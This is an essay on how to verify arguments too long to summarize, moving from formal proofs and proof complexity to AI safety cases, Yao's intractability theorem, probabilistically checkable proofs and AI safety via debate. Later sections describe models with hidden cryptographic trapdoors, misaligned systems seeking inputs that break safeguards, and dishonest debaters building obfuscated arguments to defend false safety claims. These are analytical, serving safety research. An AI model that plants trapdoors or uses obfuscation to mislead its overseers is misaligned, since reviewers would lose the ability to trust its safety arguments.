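# How a field should verify safety arguments too long for anyone to summarize

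## What it means for an argument to be too long to summarize

On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing formal proofs, which a program can check step by step. A day later, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). Reading one line a second without stopping would take more than six months, so nobody who accepted the proof that weekend had read all of it.

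Mathematicians have argued since the 1970s about how to treat proofs that no one can read in full. The developers of AI systems and the people who oversee them now face a similar difficulty. Before a powerful system goes into use, someone has to argue that it is safe enough, and someone else has to decide whether to believe the argument. If the argument is too long for one person to check, and no summary of it is convincing by itself, the decision has to rest on something other than one reader's judgment. Mathematicians have found several other grounds for accepting such proofs, but it is much less clear how many of them would also support an argument about an AI system.

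### Long arguments and non-compact ones

A long argument can still be summarized if a short version does the same job. For example, someone could show that the first million odd numbers add up to a million squared by writing out a million additions. This would be correct but unnecessary, because there is a short proof using pebbles. Enlarging a square of pebbles from n on each side to n + 1 takes 2n + 1 more pebbles, which is always the next odd number, so the first n odd numbers always add up to n squared.

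An argument is compact if some version of it is both short enough for one expert to check and strong enough to justify the conclusion. It is non-compact if no version is both. Calling an argument non-compact is a strong claim, because it covers versions that nobody has thought of yet. A length of 17 million lines shows only that one version of one proof is long. Compactness also depends on what the expert may take for granted. Alpöge's proof builds on Mathlib, Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems, and a reader who did not already accept Mathlib would have more to check.

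Every argument has some kind of summary, so it matters what a summary can do. The four-colour theorem is a good test. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976, with the help of a computer, that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) outlines the proof. If any map needed five colours, there would be a smallest such map, and it would have to contain at least one pattern from a certain list. But no map containing any of those patterns can be the smallest that needs five colours, so no such map exists.

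A reader can follow that outline in a minute. But Alfred Kempe's attempted proof of 1879 had the same outline, with four cases where Appel and Haken needed more than a thousand, and it was wrong. Because the outline fits both the failed proof and the successful one, it cannot justify belief in the theorem. A reader can learn from it what Appel and Haken showed and where the work lies, but the grounds for believing them are in the thousand cases.

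Polished writing may make a long argument harder to check. The mathematician Tao (2026) warns in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that a proof can be too slickly written. In an ordinary human proof, the hard parts show signs of difficulty, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and readers learn from these where to slow down. Polishing removes these signs, and a summary leaves most of them out.

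### Understanding, checking and trusting

Some people who ask to see an argument want to understand why its claim is true. Others want to check that each step is sound, whether or not the steps give them any insight. Many would be content with a good reason to trust whoever did the checking. An expert who reads a short proof understands and checks it at the same time, and has no need to trust anyone. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran calls a proof transferable if a relevant expert will come to believe the conclusion just by considering each of the steps. Long arguments lose this property, so achieving one of the three aims may no longer achieve the others.

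The mathematician William Thurston thought that the controversy over the four-colour proof had little to do with doubts about its correctness. People wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and the computer proof showed only that it was. Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, makes the same distinction between certifying that a conclusion follows and explaining why it holds. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), who quote Thurston in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, go further and hold that a proof no human mathematician can understand does not contribute at all to what mathematicians are doing.

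Requiring people to understand a proof may be the right standard for mathematics. It is probably the wrong one for someone deciding whether to release an AI system, who mainly needs the conclusion to be true and would welcome a certified proof even if they couldn't understand it. Understanding is still useful to them, because someone who knows why a system is safe can judge whether that reason still holds after the system changes, rather than having to get a new certificate.

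Checking without understanding is already routine. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek settled a problem about Pythagorean triples with a proof of almost 200 terabytes. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) notes that a program verified the proof and no one read it. People who believe the result therefore take it on trust, and the question is how good their reasons are. As Tao says, the correctness of a formally verified proof no longer depends on its author's reputation or diligence, but the reader still relies on the people who wrote the checking program and on those who made sure that the formal statement matches the theorem. The Lean and Mathlib communities gave reasons of this kind to trust the Riemann proof, including the agreement of several checkers written by different people. Someone who cannot read Lean can sensibly accept the theorem on that basis without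 having checked anything.

People have sent dozens of AI-generated proofs to the online database of problems posed by Paul Erdős, and Tao expects many to be correct. For a substantial number, no expert has yet volunteered to vouch for them, and several of the submitters say they are unqualified to judge. Someone reading one of these unvouched proofs has no explanation, no check, and no one to trust.

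### Tymoczko and the surveyable proof

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the four-colour proof lacked one of three features that mathematical proofs had always had. He granted that it was convincing and could be formalized, but said it was not surveyable, meaning that a single person could not read it through and check it. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* quotes Appel and Haken's own account of what a reader faced: 50 pages of text and diagrams, 85 pages with almost 2,500 further diagrams, 400 pages of microfiche, and about 1,200 hours of computer time. No one could redo the computer's work by hand in a lifetime.

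Belief in the theorem therefore depended on the reliability of a computer, which Tymoczko argued is a matter of "a complex set of empirical factors". The mathematical physicist Oscar Lanford's rule for such proofs illustrates this complexity. It required the author to prove the program correct and to understand how the computer rounds numbers and how its operating system shares out time. Tymoczko therefore saw running the program as a kind of experiment, and the four-colour theorem as the first that mathematicians knew partly from experience. Since he accepted the theorem as knowledge, he concluded that the concept of proof had to change.

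Paul Teller answered in 1980 that this confuses a proof with the verification of a proof. He pointed out that if I cannot follow a good mathematician's complicated proof, I may worry about whether it is correct, but that does not make it a proof in some new sense. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker objected instead that calculation had always had an empirical element, whether a person or a machine carried it out, so the four-colour proof introduced nothing new. Dag Prawitz later agreed with Tymoczko that the theorem rests partly on experience but denied that this makes it shaky, since a computer's report of having found a proof can deserve more trust than a person's. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) disputes that the theorem rests even partly on experience, arguing that a program's output can give the kind of warrant that ordinary proofs give, though strictly speaking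 only for what the program established about 1,834 particular graphs.

Teller seems right about the word "proof". But Teller concedes that verification had changed, and that accepting the theorem now meant assessing machines and programs as well as reasoning, which is the part of Tymoczko's case that matters outside philosophy. Tymoczko used "survey" loosely, as Secco and Pereira note, sometimes to mean taking in at a glance and sometimes to mean verifying step by step. They borrow a useful distinction from O. Bradley Bassler. A proof is locally surveyable if someone can go through all its steps, and globally surveyable if someone can grasp why those steps together would be enough. An expert can have a global grasp of the four-colour proof with no hope of going through all its steps.

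### The arithmetic of length

A simple calculation makes any long argument look hopeless. Suppose that each step is correct with probability p, and that errors in different steps are independent. Then all n steps are correct with probability pⁿ. For a careful author with p = 0.999, the probability that every step is correct is about 0.37 for a thousand steps and about 1 in 22,000 for ten thousand. *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths* (Viteri and DeDeo, 2020) traces the worry back to David Hume and puts the break-even point at about seven hundred steps, beyond which a proof is more likely than not to contain an error. An argument of 17 million steps would need an error rate of about one in 25 million steps to have even odds of being flawless.

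Mathematics clearly does better than this, partly because a proof can contain errors and still reach a true conclusion. Weatherall and Wolfson observe that published proofs often contain errors, many of them trivial to fix. In *Reliability of mathematical inference*, Avigad (2019) asks how mathematicians manage to be reliable when full formal derivations are so fragile and complex, and attributes much of their reliability to practices that tolerate small mistakes. So few people care about the 0.37, which is the chance that nothing will ever need correcting.

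Proofs also differ from chains in that two lines of reasoning may support the same point, so that either would do if the other failed. With the error rate above, a single chain of 200 steps contains a mistake about 18 percent of the time, while two independent lines of 100 steps both fail less than 1 percent of the time. Viteri and DeDeo looked for this sort of structure in 48 proofs that mathematicians had built with Coq, a proof assistant (software for writing and checking formal proofs). They modelled each proof as a network of claims that support each other, and asked how confident a reasoner who gets one step in a hundred wrong would end up. For the four-colour theorem, with more than 12,000 claims in the network, the answer was about 0.99, whereas multiplying together the probabilities that each step is right would give a decimal with more than fifty zeros after the point.

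This result explains why mathematicians feel sure of long proofs, but it doesn't establish whether they should. In the model, a conclusion that already looks plausible also supports the steps that lead to it, and Viteri and DeDeo say that the same kind of network can describe false beliefs.

Errors share causes, so assuming that they are independent is also risky. An author who has misread a definition misreads it everywhere, and two reviewers with the same training are apt to miss the same gap. This does not lower the 0.37, because more arguments are free of errors when errors cluster, but it does make redundancy less effective. If the two lines of 100 steps both depend on one lemma with a 5 percent chance of being false, the chance of losing both lines is at least 5 percent, however sound the other steps are.

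Real proofs do contain claims like that lemma. In Viteri and DeDeo's networks, most claims support only a few others, but a small fraction have hundreds of times the average influence. Doubt spreads through a network as easily as belief does. Modules, which are clusters of claims with many links to each other and few to the rest of the network, limit the spread of doubt because a reader can become confident of one cluster without having settled the others.

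### The form of a safety case

Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries write long arguments called safety cases, and AI developers have begun to adopt the practice. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes the British Ministry of Defence's standard, which calls for a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that makes "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. The word "comprehensible" is hard to apply to a non-compact argument, which no single expert can comprehend and check as a whole.

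A safety case starts from a main claim, breaks it into sub-claims, and ends in evidence. Feakins and colleagues draw one up for an advanced AI system, with controls during development, at release and afterwards. A much smaller example on the same pattern might look like this:

- **Claim:** this chatbot, as the company offers it to the public, will not give anyone substantial help in making a chemical weapon.
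  - **Sub-claim:** the model knows little that would help. *Evidence:* records of the documents that the company removed from the training data, and chemists' ratings of the model's answers.
  - **Sub-claim:** the model refuses to share what it does know. *Evidence:* results from testers who spent weeks trying to get round the refusals.
  - **Sub-claim:** the company will notice and block users who succeed anyway. *Evidence:* the share of planted test requests that its monitoring caught.

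Besides presenting evidence, somebody has to argue that weeks of testing were enough and that the three sub-claims together cover every route to the harm, including theft of the model. Feakins and colleagues criticize a published template for omitting this reasoning and placing evidence directly under the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. The example above fits on half a page, as the outline of the four-colour proof does, but the test results and the reasoning about them could fill volumes.

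A safety case differs from a proof mainly in its premises. A mathematician begins from axioms and theorems that other mathematicians accept. The premises of a safety case are findings about the world, such as that the testers were skilled enough or that the model behaves in use as it did under test, and any of them may be false. If a case needs twenty independent premises and each is 95 percent likely, the probability that all twenty hold is 0.36, about the same as the probability that the thousand-step proof is correct. Checking the logic cannot raise that probability. Safety engineers do not expect certainty. They remove the hazards they can, reduce the others, and record the residual risk, and then a designated risk owner decides whether to accept it.

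A developer usually writes the safety case for its own system and stands to gain when others accept it. Mathematicians also gain when their proofs are accepted, but a proof checker gives the same verdict whoever wrote the proof, and no comparable check governs which tests a developer runs and which results it includes. The result can be what engineers call "paper safety", a safety case that only rubber-stamps a decision. The developer's stake also undermines estimates of error based on an argument's length, because those estimates treat errors as accidents. An error that makes the system look dangerous will probably prompt someone at the company to look again, while one that makes it look safe may not, so a reviewer should expect that the remaining mistakes tend to make the system look safer than it is.

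## What logic says about the shortest possible proof

Proving that an argument is non-compact requires ruling out every possible short version of it. Logicians and computer scientists do prove such results, called lower bounds, but each applies only to proofs that follow a particular set of rules.

Kurt Gödel showed in 1936 how to construct short sentences whose shortest proofs are extremely long. Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Consider the sentence "Peano arithmetic has no proof of this sentence shorter than a googolplex symbols", where a googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. If there were a proof that short, the sentence would be false, and Peano arithmetic could also prove it false by checking each step of the short proof. A consistent system cannot prove both a sentence and its negation, so if Peano arithmetic is consistent, no proof that short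 exists and the sentence is true. It does have a longer proof, because there are only finitely many strings of fewer than a googolplex symbols, and a proof can check each one and confirm that none proves the sentence.

The reasoning in that paragraph is short because it assumes that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove. Adding this assumption as an axiom allows a short formal proof of the same sentence. Gödel showed more generally that a stronger system has drastically shorter proofs of some theorems that the weaker system can also prove.

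The shorter proof requires the reader to accept one more assumption. An added assumption can shorten a safety case in the same way. If the reader grants that the model will behave in use exactly as it did under test, volumes of reasoning about test results shrink to a line, but the whole case then depends on that premise.

### Three pigeons and two holes

Gödel's sentence is about its own proofs, but ordinary statements can also require very long proofs. One example is the pigeonhole principle, the fact that n + 1 pigeons do not fit into n holes if each hole takes at most one pigeon. This is obvious to anyone who can count, but some methods of proof have no direct way to count.

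One of these is resolution, which works on statements of the form "this or that". It lets one conclude "Q or R" from "P or Q" and "not P or R", since P is either true or false. To prove that something is impossible, one writes down the conditions it would have to meet and applies the rule until two lines contradict each other.

Take pigeons A, B and C and holes 1 and 2, and write A1 for "pigeon A is in hole 1". The standard encoding, which Grosof, Zhang and Heule (2022), in *Towards the shortest DRAT proof of the Pigeonhole Principle*, also use, has nine conditions in this case:

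- **Every pigeon is in a hole:** A1 or A2; B1 or B2; C1 or C2.
- **No two pigeons share hole 1:** not A1 or not B1; not A1 or not C1; not B1 or not C1.
- **No two pigeons share hole 2:** not A2 or not B2; not A2 or not C2; not B2 or not C2.

Eleven steps of resolution are enough to reach a contradiction:

1. "A1 or A2" and "not A1 or not B1" give "A2 or not B1".
2. That and "not A2 or not C2" give "not B1 or not C2".
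3. That and "C1 or C2" give "not B1 or C1".
4. That and "not B1 or not C1" give "not B1".
5. That and "B1 or B2" give "B2".
6. "B2" and "not A2 or not B2" give "not A2".
7. "B2" and "not B2 or not C2" give "not C2".
8. "not A2" and "A1 or A2" give "A1".
9. "not C2" and "C1 or C2" give "C1".
10. "A1" and "not A1 or not C1" give "not C1".
11. "C1" and "not C1" contradict each other.

In words, B cannot be in hole 1, because A and C would then both need hole 2. So B is in hole 2, and now A and C both need hole 1.

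Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the length of every resolution proof of the pigeonhole principle grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. He considered the near misses, in which every hole has a pigeon and one pigeon is left over. Any resolution proof has to deal with all of them, and it does so through long lines that each cover only a tiny share, so it needs a huge number of lines. *Exponential Resolution Lower Bounds for Weak Pigeonhole Principle and Perfect Matching Formulas* (2019) adds that proofs of exponential length do exist, so Haken's lower bound is close to the length of the shortest proof.

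Extra pigeons make the principle more obvious, but they don't make it easy to prove by resolution. Raz's *P ≠ NP, Propositional Proof Complexity, and Resolution Lower Bounds* describes a bound under which proof length grows at least as fast as 2 to the power of the cube root of n, for any number of pigeons.

These bounds matter in practice because the programs engineers use to solve large logical problems mostly search for resolution proofs. Grosof and colleagues ran two of the best, CaDiCaL and Kissat, on the pigeonhole principle. The length of the resulting proofs grew exponentially with the number of holes, and beyond ten holes they were far longer than proofs people had constructed by hand.

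### How new definitions shorten a proof

The hand-made proofs go back to Stephen Cook, who found in 1976 that the exponential growth disappears if a proof may introduce new definitions. Cook's idea is to remove one pigeon and close one hole. If another pigeon was in the closed hole, it moves to the hole that the removed pigeon left. If the original pigeons all fitted, the remaining pigeons must fit in the remaining holes.

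With three pigeons, C leaves and hole 2 closes. A\* stands for "A1, or both A2 and C1", which is true when A ends up in hole 1 after the move. B\* stands for "B1, or both B2 and C1". The nine conditions imply that A\* and B\* are both true, and also that they cannot both be true, since two pigeons would then share the only remaining hole.

The definitions don't shorten the proof in so small a case. Cook's method adds 13 lines by Grosof and colleagues' formula, compared with the eleven above. But the number of lines grows only like n⁴/4. For 101 pigeons and 100 holes it is 26,169,100, which is well within reach of a computer. Grosof and colleagues reduced this to 2,456,527 by adding further definitions that state more concisely that a hole has room for only one pigeon.

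The principle was the same throughout, and only the permitted vocabulary changed. Lemmas can also keep a proof short. *Cirquent calculus deepened* (2007) mentions proofs of the principle that use lemmas and are of manageable length, in systems close to those in logic textbooks. All the short proofs of the principle then known relied on definitions, lemmas or a rule of substitution, each of which lets an author bring in a formula that is not part of the original statement. A person who counts the pigeons does the same, since the nine conditions do not mention numbers of pigeons.

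A richer vocabulary does not always make short proofs possible, though. In one extension of resolution, a line can also state whether an odd or even number of the variables in a list are true. *An exponential lower bound for the bit pigeonhole principle* (2026) proves that this system still has no short proof of a version of the pigeonhole principle in which each pigeon carries its hole's number in binary. The length of the shortest proof grows at least as fast as 2 to the power of a constant times n/(log n)², and the paper's explicit bound has a formal proof.

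Much less is known about stronger systems. According to *Prove any superpolynomial lower bound for AC0[p]-Frege*, as of August 2026 nobody had shown that any family of formulas needs very long proofs in a system that combines simple textbook logic with counting modulo a prime. Full textbook logic includes that system, so nobody had such a bound for it either. Mathematicians and safety engineers reason with even richer vocabularies. If a developer says its safety argument cannot be shorter, a reviewer can ask which definitions and lemmas the developer tried. The proof lengths researchers have measured for trained networks are also only those of the best proofs so far, so shorter proofs may exist.

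### Short proofs for every tautology

In 1979, Cook and Robert Reckhow answered a precise version of the question of whether some vocabulary would give everything a short proof. A tautology is a formula that is true whatever truth values its variables take. They defined a proof system as any format for proofs of tautologies in which a program can check a proof in time at most some fixed power of the proof's length. They proved that some proof system has short proofs of every tautology if and only if NP equals coNP.

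NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a program can check quickly. For example, a completed grid is a certificate that a sudoku has a solution. coNP is the class for which every "no" has such a certificate. Whether a formula is a tautology belongs to coNP, because any assignment that makes the formula false is a certificate for "no".

The theorem has a short proof. If some proof system had a short proof of every tautology, those proofs would be certificates for "yes", which would put the tautology question in NP as well. Every other question in coNP can be translated into a question about tautologies, so the two classes would be equal. Conversely, if the classes are equal, every tautology has a short certificate, and those certificates can serve as the proofs in a proof system.

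Most experts expect the classes to differ. If so, every format, including those not yet invented, leaves some tautologies with only long proofs. This result would not identify a single formula as hard to prove in every format, because someone could adopt a format that includes any particular tautology as an axiom. That would persuade only people who already believed the tautology, so the question of what an expert may take for granted remains.

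Nobody has proved that NP and coNP differ. If they do, then P, the class of questions that a program can answer quickly, cannot equal NP, because a quick method for answering "yes" or "no" works equally well with the answers swapped. So a proof that they differ would also settle P versus NP, which the computer scientist Lance Fortnow still described as open on December 3, 2026, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*. But P could differ from NP even if NP equals coNP. Krajicek (2026), in *On NP ∩ coNP proof complexity generators*, derives the difference between NP and coNP from two unproved assumptions.

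On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. The next day, Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put the probability that P ≠ NP at 96 percent. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, quote Aaronson as feeling that a proof "is not far". Fortnow does not expect to see one in his lifetime, from a person or a machine. Even if a proof that P ≠ NP comes soon, it would not by itself show that any tautologies have only long proofs.

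### The "Alignment Trap"

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) applies this theory to AI and concludes that verifying the safety of a powerful system is computationally intractable. Yao models an AI system as a policy, a rule that assigns an output to every input, and calls the policy perfectly safe if no input leads to a harmful output. The central theorem is that deciding whether a policy is perfectly safe is coNP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any question in coNP.

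Yao makes four assumptions. First, the system can produce any pattern of yes and no answers on m chosen inputs. (The proof actually needs a slightly different ability, to evaluate any logical formula with m variables.) Second, verification has to cover every input, not just typical ones. Third, more error never means less risk. Fourth, society tolerates less error as systems become more capable, until the permitted error rate approaches zero.

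Yao's proof turns a formula into a policy that reads its input as an assignment of true and false to the variables, and does something harmful only if that assignment makes the formula false. The policy is perfectly safe exactly if the formula is a tautology. A method that could quickly verify any policy could therefore quickly recognize any tautology, and if P ≠ NP, no such method exists. Deciding whether a policy is perfectly safe is also in coNP, because a single harmful input shows that it is unsafe. This assumes that a program can quickly recognize a harmful output, which may be the hardest part of verifying a real chatbot.

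One example of such a policy would be a chatbot that reads its input as a plan for putting 101 pigeons in 100 holes, and misbehaves only if the plan gives every pigeon its own hole. The chatbot is safe because no such plan exists. Trying every input would take longer than the age of the universe, and a verifier limited to resolution would need an exponentially long proof. Cook's definitions allow a proof of about 26 million lines, while a person who understands what the chatbot does can explain why it is safe in one sentence.

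Yao extends the theorem to verifiers that tolerate some error, as long as the permitted error rate is below 2⁻ᵐ. A formula with m variables has 2ᵐ inputs, so a policy that fails on only one has an error rate of 2⁻ᵐ, and a verifier that permits less error must still distinguish that policy from a perfect one. Yao then argues that, for any sufficiently complex system, verification is intractable at the error rates required in fields such as aviation, around one in a billion.

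This gets the arithmetic backwards. The limit 2⁻ᵐ shrinks as m grows, so one in a billion is below it only when m is 29 or less. With 29 variables there are about 537 million inputs, and a computer can try them all. With more variables, the proof no longer applies to an error rate of one in a billion, and random testing becomes an option. Three billion random tests without a failure would give 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in a billion, however many variables there are. Testing still has its ordinary difficulties, which are unrelated to coNP. Three billion is a lot of tests, and they are informative only if the test inputs resemble those in real use and someone can recognize the failures.

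### Systems built to be checked

Even for perfect safety, the theorem rules out only a quick method that works for every policy. A developer has to verify just one system and has some control over its design. Suppose a company puts a simple gate between a model and its users that passes a reply only if it appears on a list of a thousand approved replies. If the gate works and the approved replies are harmless in any conversation, then no user receives a harmful reply. This proof is the same length for any model behind the gate, including one of Yao's hardest cases. The resulting chatbot would not be very useful, and replies are not the only route to harm, but the example shows that a particular system can have a short safety argument even though the worst case is hard.

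Yao accepts part of this. Two of the paper's three proposed ways forward are to limit what systems can do so that verification stays feasible and to look for designs that are safe by construction. But Yao defends the focus on the worst case, arguing that a capable system with the wrong goals will search for the rare inputs on which its safeguards break. For this reason, Yao rejects the comparison between advanced AI and Quicksort, a sorting method that programmers accept because it is fast on nearly all inputs and slow on only a few.

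That is a good reason to consider every input to a system, including unlikely ones, but not to consider every possible system. The theorem's verification problem is hard because the verifier has to handle any policy that anyone might build, and a search for rare inputs by one particular system does not turn it into a different policy. Yao's theorem about audits similarly shows that for any finite set of tests, there is a policy that passes them all and is still catastrophic on some other input. This is a good argument against relying on a fixed set of tests, but it does not make any particular system that passes them likely to be dangerous.

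Hardness results of this kind also describe what happens as problems grow without limit, and they may not tell us anything about problems small enough to fit in a computer. Fortnow points out that even if P ≠ NP, programs could still work well on the problems people care about. A theoretical speedup can also make no practical difference. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that certain logical problems take exponential time in the worst case. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the new algorithm amounts to trying every possibility unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, so it makes no difference on any real computer. But the theory shouldn't be dismissed altogether, because ordinary solvers run into the pigeonhole bounds at around ten holes.

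The harder objection to the gate example is that developers do not design a large model line by line. Training sets billions of numerical weights, and ordinary training does not favour weights that make the model easy to check. A developer who wants a short safety argument has to aim for one from the start and will probably give up some capability to get it.

Someone could also deliberately make a system hard to verify. Yao describes a policy with a hidden trapdoor that depends on a secret cryptographic key, and argues that no efficient alignment method could remove it. As described, the trapdoor opens on about half of all inputs, so ten random tests would expose it more than 99.9 percent of the time. A trapdoor that opened on a single secret input would be far more dangerous, because random tests would almost certainly miss it. A reviewer would then have to rely on evidence about how the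 system was built and who had access to it.

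## Checking a long argument without reading all of it

The simplest way to check an argument too long to read in full is to check a random sample of its steps. This works badly when mistakes are rare. If one step in a million-step argument is wrong, a reviewer who checks 1,000 steps at random has a 0.1 percent chance of finding it, and would have to check half the argument for an even chance. If one step in a hundred is wrong, however, a reviewer who checks only 300 has about a 95 percent chance of finding a bad one.

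Random checks can show that most steps are sound, but a proof with one unsound step in a million may still prove nothing. Computer scientists have known since the 1990s that a reader can check a proof far better if its author writes it in a special form or answers questions about it. It is harder to determine whether this also works for arguments that depend on human judgement, and researchers were still publishing new results on that problem in October 2026.

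### Making one mistake show up everywhere

Suppose a proof is a list of a million numbers. Exactly one polynomial of degree below a million takes those values at the points 1 to 1,000,000, and the author can write out its values at 100 million points instead. The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime, which keeps the numbers small. Two different polynomials of this kind agree at fewer than a million points, so changing one number in the original list changes more than 99 percent of the numbers in the new list.

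A wrong proof can be written this way too, so the author also has to express the rules of logic as equations that the polynomial must satisfy. If any step breaks a rule, the equations fail at a large share of the points, and a reader who tests a few random points will probably notice. The reader needs another random test to check that the long list comes from a single polynomial.

Computer scientists call a proof probabilistically checkable if it is written so that reading a few randomly chosen bits is likely to expose a flaw. The PCP theorem, proved in the 1990s, guarantees that any proof a program can check efficiently can be rewritten in this form. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) says that reading just three randomly chosen bits of the proof can be enough for a useful check. If each check has a one in two chance of exposing a flawed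 proof, 20 independent checks will all miss the flaw about one time in a million, however long the proof is.

The encoding needs a fully formal proof, because every rule of inference has to become an equation. No equation can establish the factual premises of a safety case. Once a complete formal proof exists, a computer can usually check every line anyway. The PCP theorem can save the checker a lot of time, but the author still has to make the argument formal.

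### Asking questions

Suppose a colour-blind person has two balls that look identical, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. The colour-blind person hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again, and asks whether they have changed places. A friend who sees two colours always answers correctly. If the balls were the same colour, the friend could only guess, and would get 20 answers in a row right about one time in a million.

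This is a simple interactive proof, in which a verifier questions a prover without having to trust it. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a verifier with limited time can use such questioning to check the result of any computation that needs only a reasonable amount of memory, even one that would take exponentially long to run. His result assumes that the prover has unlimited computing power.

Shamir's verifier has to know exactly what the computation does at each step. If a step consists of asking a person for a judgement, the verifier can see the answer but not the procedure that produced it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras point out that Shamir's theorem and the PCP theorem are false for computations that include such steps. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain why no interactive proof can cover all such computations. If the conclusion depends on every judgement being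 right, the verifier has to check them all and saves no work.

### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed recovering the saving by adding a second prover. Two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, who decides which gave the most true and useful information. The paper proposed debate mainly as a training method, on the hypothesis that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", so that systems rewarded for winning would learn to be honest. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) outlines a safety case for a system trained this way, but a reviewer could also use debate to examine a safety argument directly.

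A debate can be short because it follows only one line of argument. In an example from Irving and colleagues, one debater recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an express service takes only two weeks. Neither lists the other advantages of each place, because one objection the opponent can't answer is enough to win.

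In a debate between Alice and Bob, Alice might support a claim with ten sub-claims that together imply it. Bob disputes one of the ten, Alice supports that one with ten more, and they continue for six levels. The whole argument has a million claims at the bottom, but the judge sees only the 60 sub-claims along one path. The judge confirms that each group of ten supports the claim above it, then decides whether the last disputed claim is true.

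If Alice's main claim is false, at least one of its ten sub-claims must be false, and so must at least one of the ten below that one, all the way down. If Bob can always recognize a false sub-claim, he can follow false sub-claims down to the bottom, and Alice loses. If all the sub-claims are true, there is no false one for Bob to find. Irving and colleagues proved that with perfect play, debate can settle any problem in the class covered by Shamir's theorem. Chen and colleagues note that this remains true when some steps are human judgements.

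Irving and colleagues also imagined a judge who has to check a proof thousands of pages long in an unfamiliar area of mathematics. One debater says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. The other answers that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem, and they continue until they disagree about one inference simple enough to judge without knowing what its terms mean. The first debater cannot keep moving on to other lemmas, because they have already said which mistake comes first. Irving and colleagues expected this to leave readers uneasy, and they thought experiments should test whether people can judge such debates well enough.

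In theory, the judge has very little to read, although Bob still has to find the mistake. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers computations built from simple logical operations, with Alice writing down the result of each one. The judge needs to read about log₂(s) + 3 bits for a computation with s operations. For a million operations that is 23 bits, of which 20 identify the operation Bob disputes and three give its result and its two inputs.

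### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people who argued about physics problems, and reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate.

One example uses the factors of a very large number. Suppose a number is the product of two different large primes, so it has exactly one prime factor below its square root. A standard test quickly shows that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and no fast way to find them is known. Now suppose Alice claims that the number is prime. In a version of the argument with ten branches, she divides the possible factors up to the square root into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor.

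Exactly one of the ten claims is false. Bob knows this from running the test, but to say which one, he would need to know roughly where the factor is. A guess is right one time in ten. If Alice keeps dividing the chosen range into ten, for six levels in all, Bob has a one in a million chance of ending in the right range, which is no better than picking one of the million smallest ranges at random.

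Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this trick to fool a judge. Bob could explain that a false claim about a range of factors is very hard to spot, so failing to find one shouldn't reassure anyone. They were more worried about a general recipe for arguments with no such obvious sign.

To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both A and "if A, then F". For example, to defend the false claim that a model has no hidden trapdoor, she might say that the contractor who prepared its training data was honest, and that if the contractor was honest, the model has no trapdoor. Exactly one of the two assertions is false. If A is true, the second is false, because F is false. If A is false, the first is false and the second is true, because logicians count an "if" statement as true whenever its first half is false.

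Alice can then defend A in the same way, by picking another statement B with even odds and asserting:

- If B, then A.
- If "if B, then A" is true, then A.

The statements "if B, then A" and "if not B, then A" together imply A. If A is true, both are true. If A is false, exactly one of them is false, the first if B is true and the second if B is false. Alice splits "if A, then F" in the same way, using a further statement C. This gives four assertions, of which exactly one is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Twenty rounds of splitting produce just over a million assertions, still with only one that is false.

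The judge now has a long argument that one debater says probably contains no mistakes and the other says must contain one somewhere. The judge would be in nearly the same position if the argument were sound and the critic were lying, because almost every step the judge checks in an obfuscated argument is correct, as every step in a sound one would be.

Honest arguments are not reliably simpler, either. In the physics debates, an honest argument could reach about 30 steps with less than half of it written out, and an error in any of many steps could undermine it. The judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure of a step to side with the honest debater. An expert may also know the answer from long experience, but need a different and much longer argument for someone without that experience. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* similarly points out that an argument can be short in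 a form that an AI system can judge, but infeasibly long in a form that people can judge.

Obfuscation is the central difficulty for non-compact arguments. An expert can read a compact argument without needing a debate about it, but a reviewer of a non-compact argument depends on a critic to find any flaw. The argument is obfuscated when no available critic can find the flaw. The reviewer must then check steps at random, with a 0.1 percent chance of finding the flaw for every thousand steps checked in a million-step argument. Even an honest developer might put forward a long safety argument with a mistake that neither the developer nor anyone else can locate.

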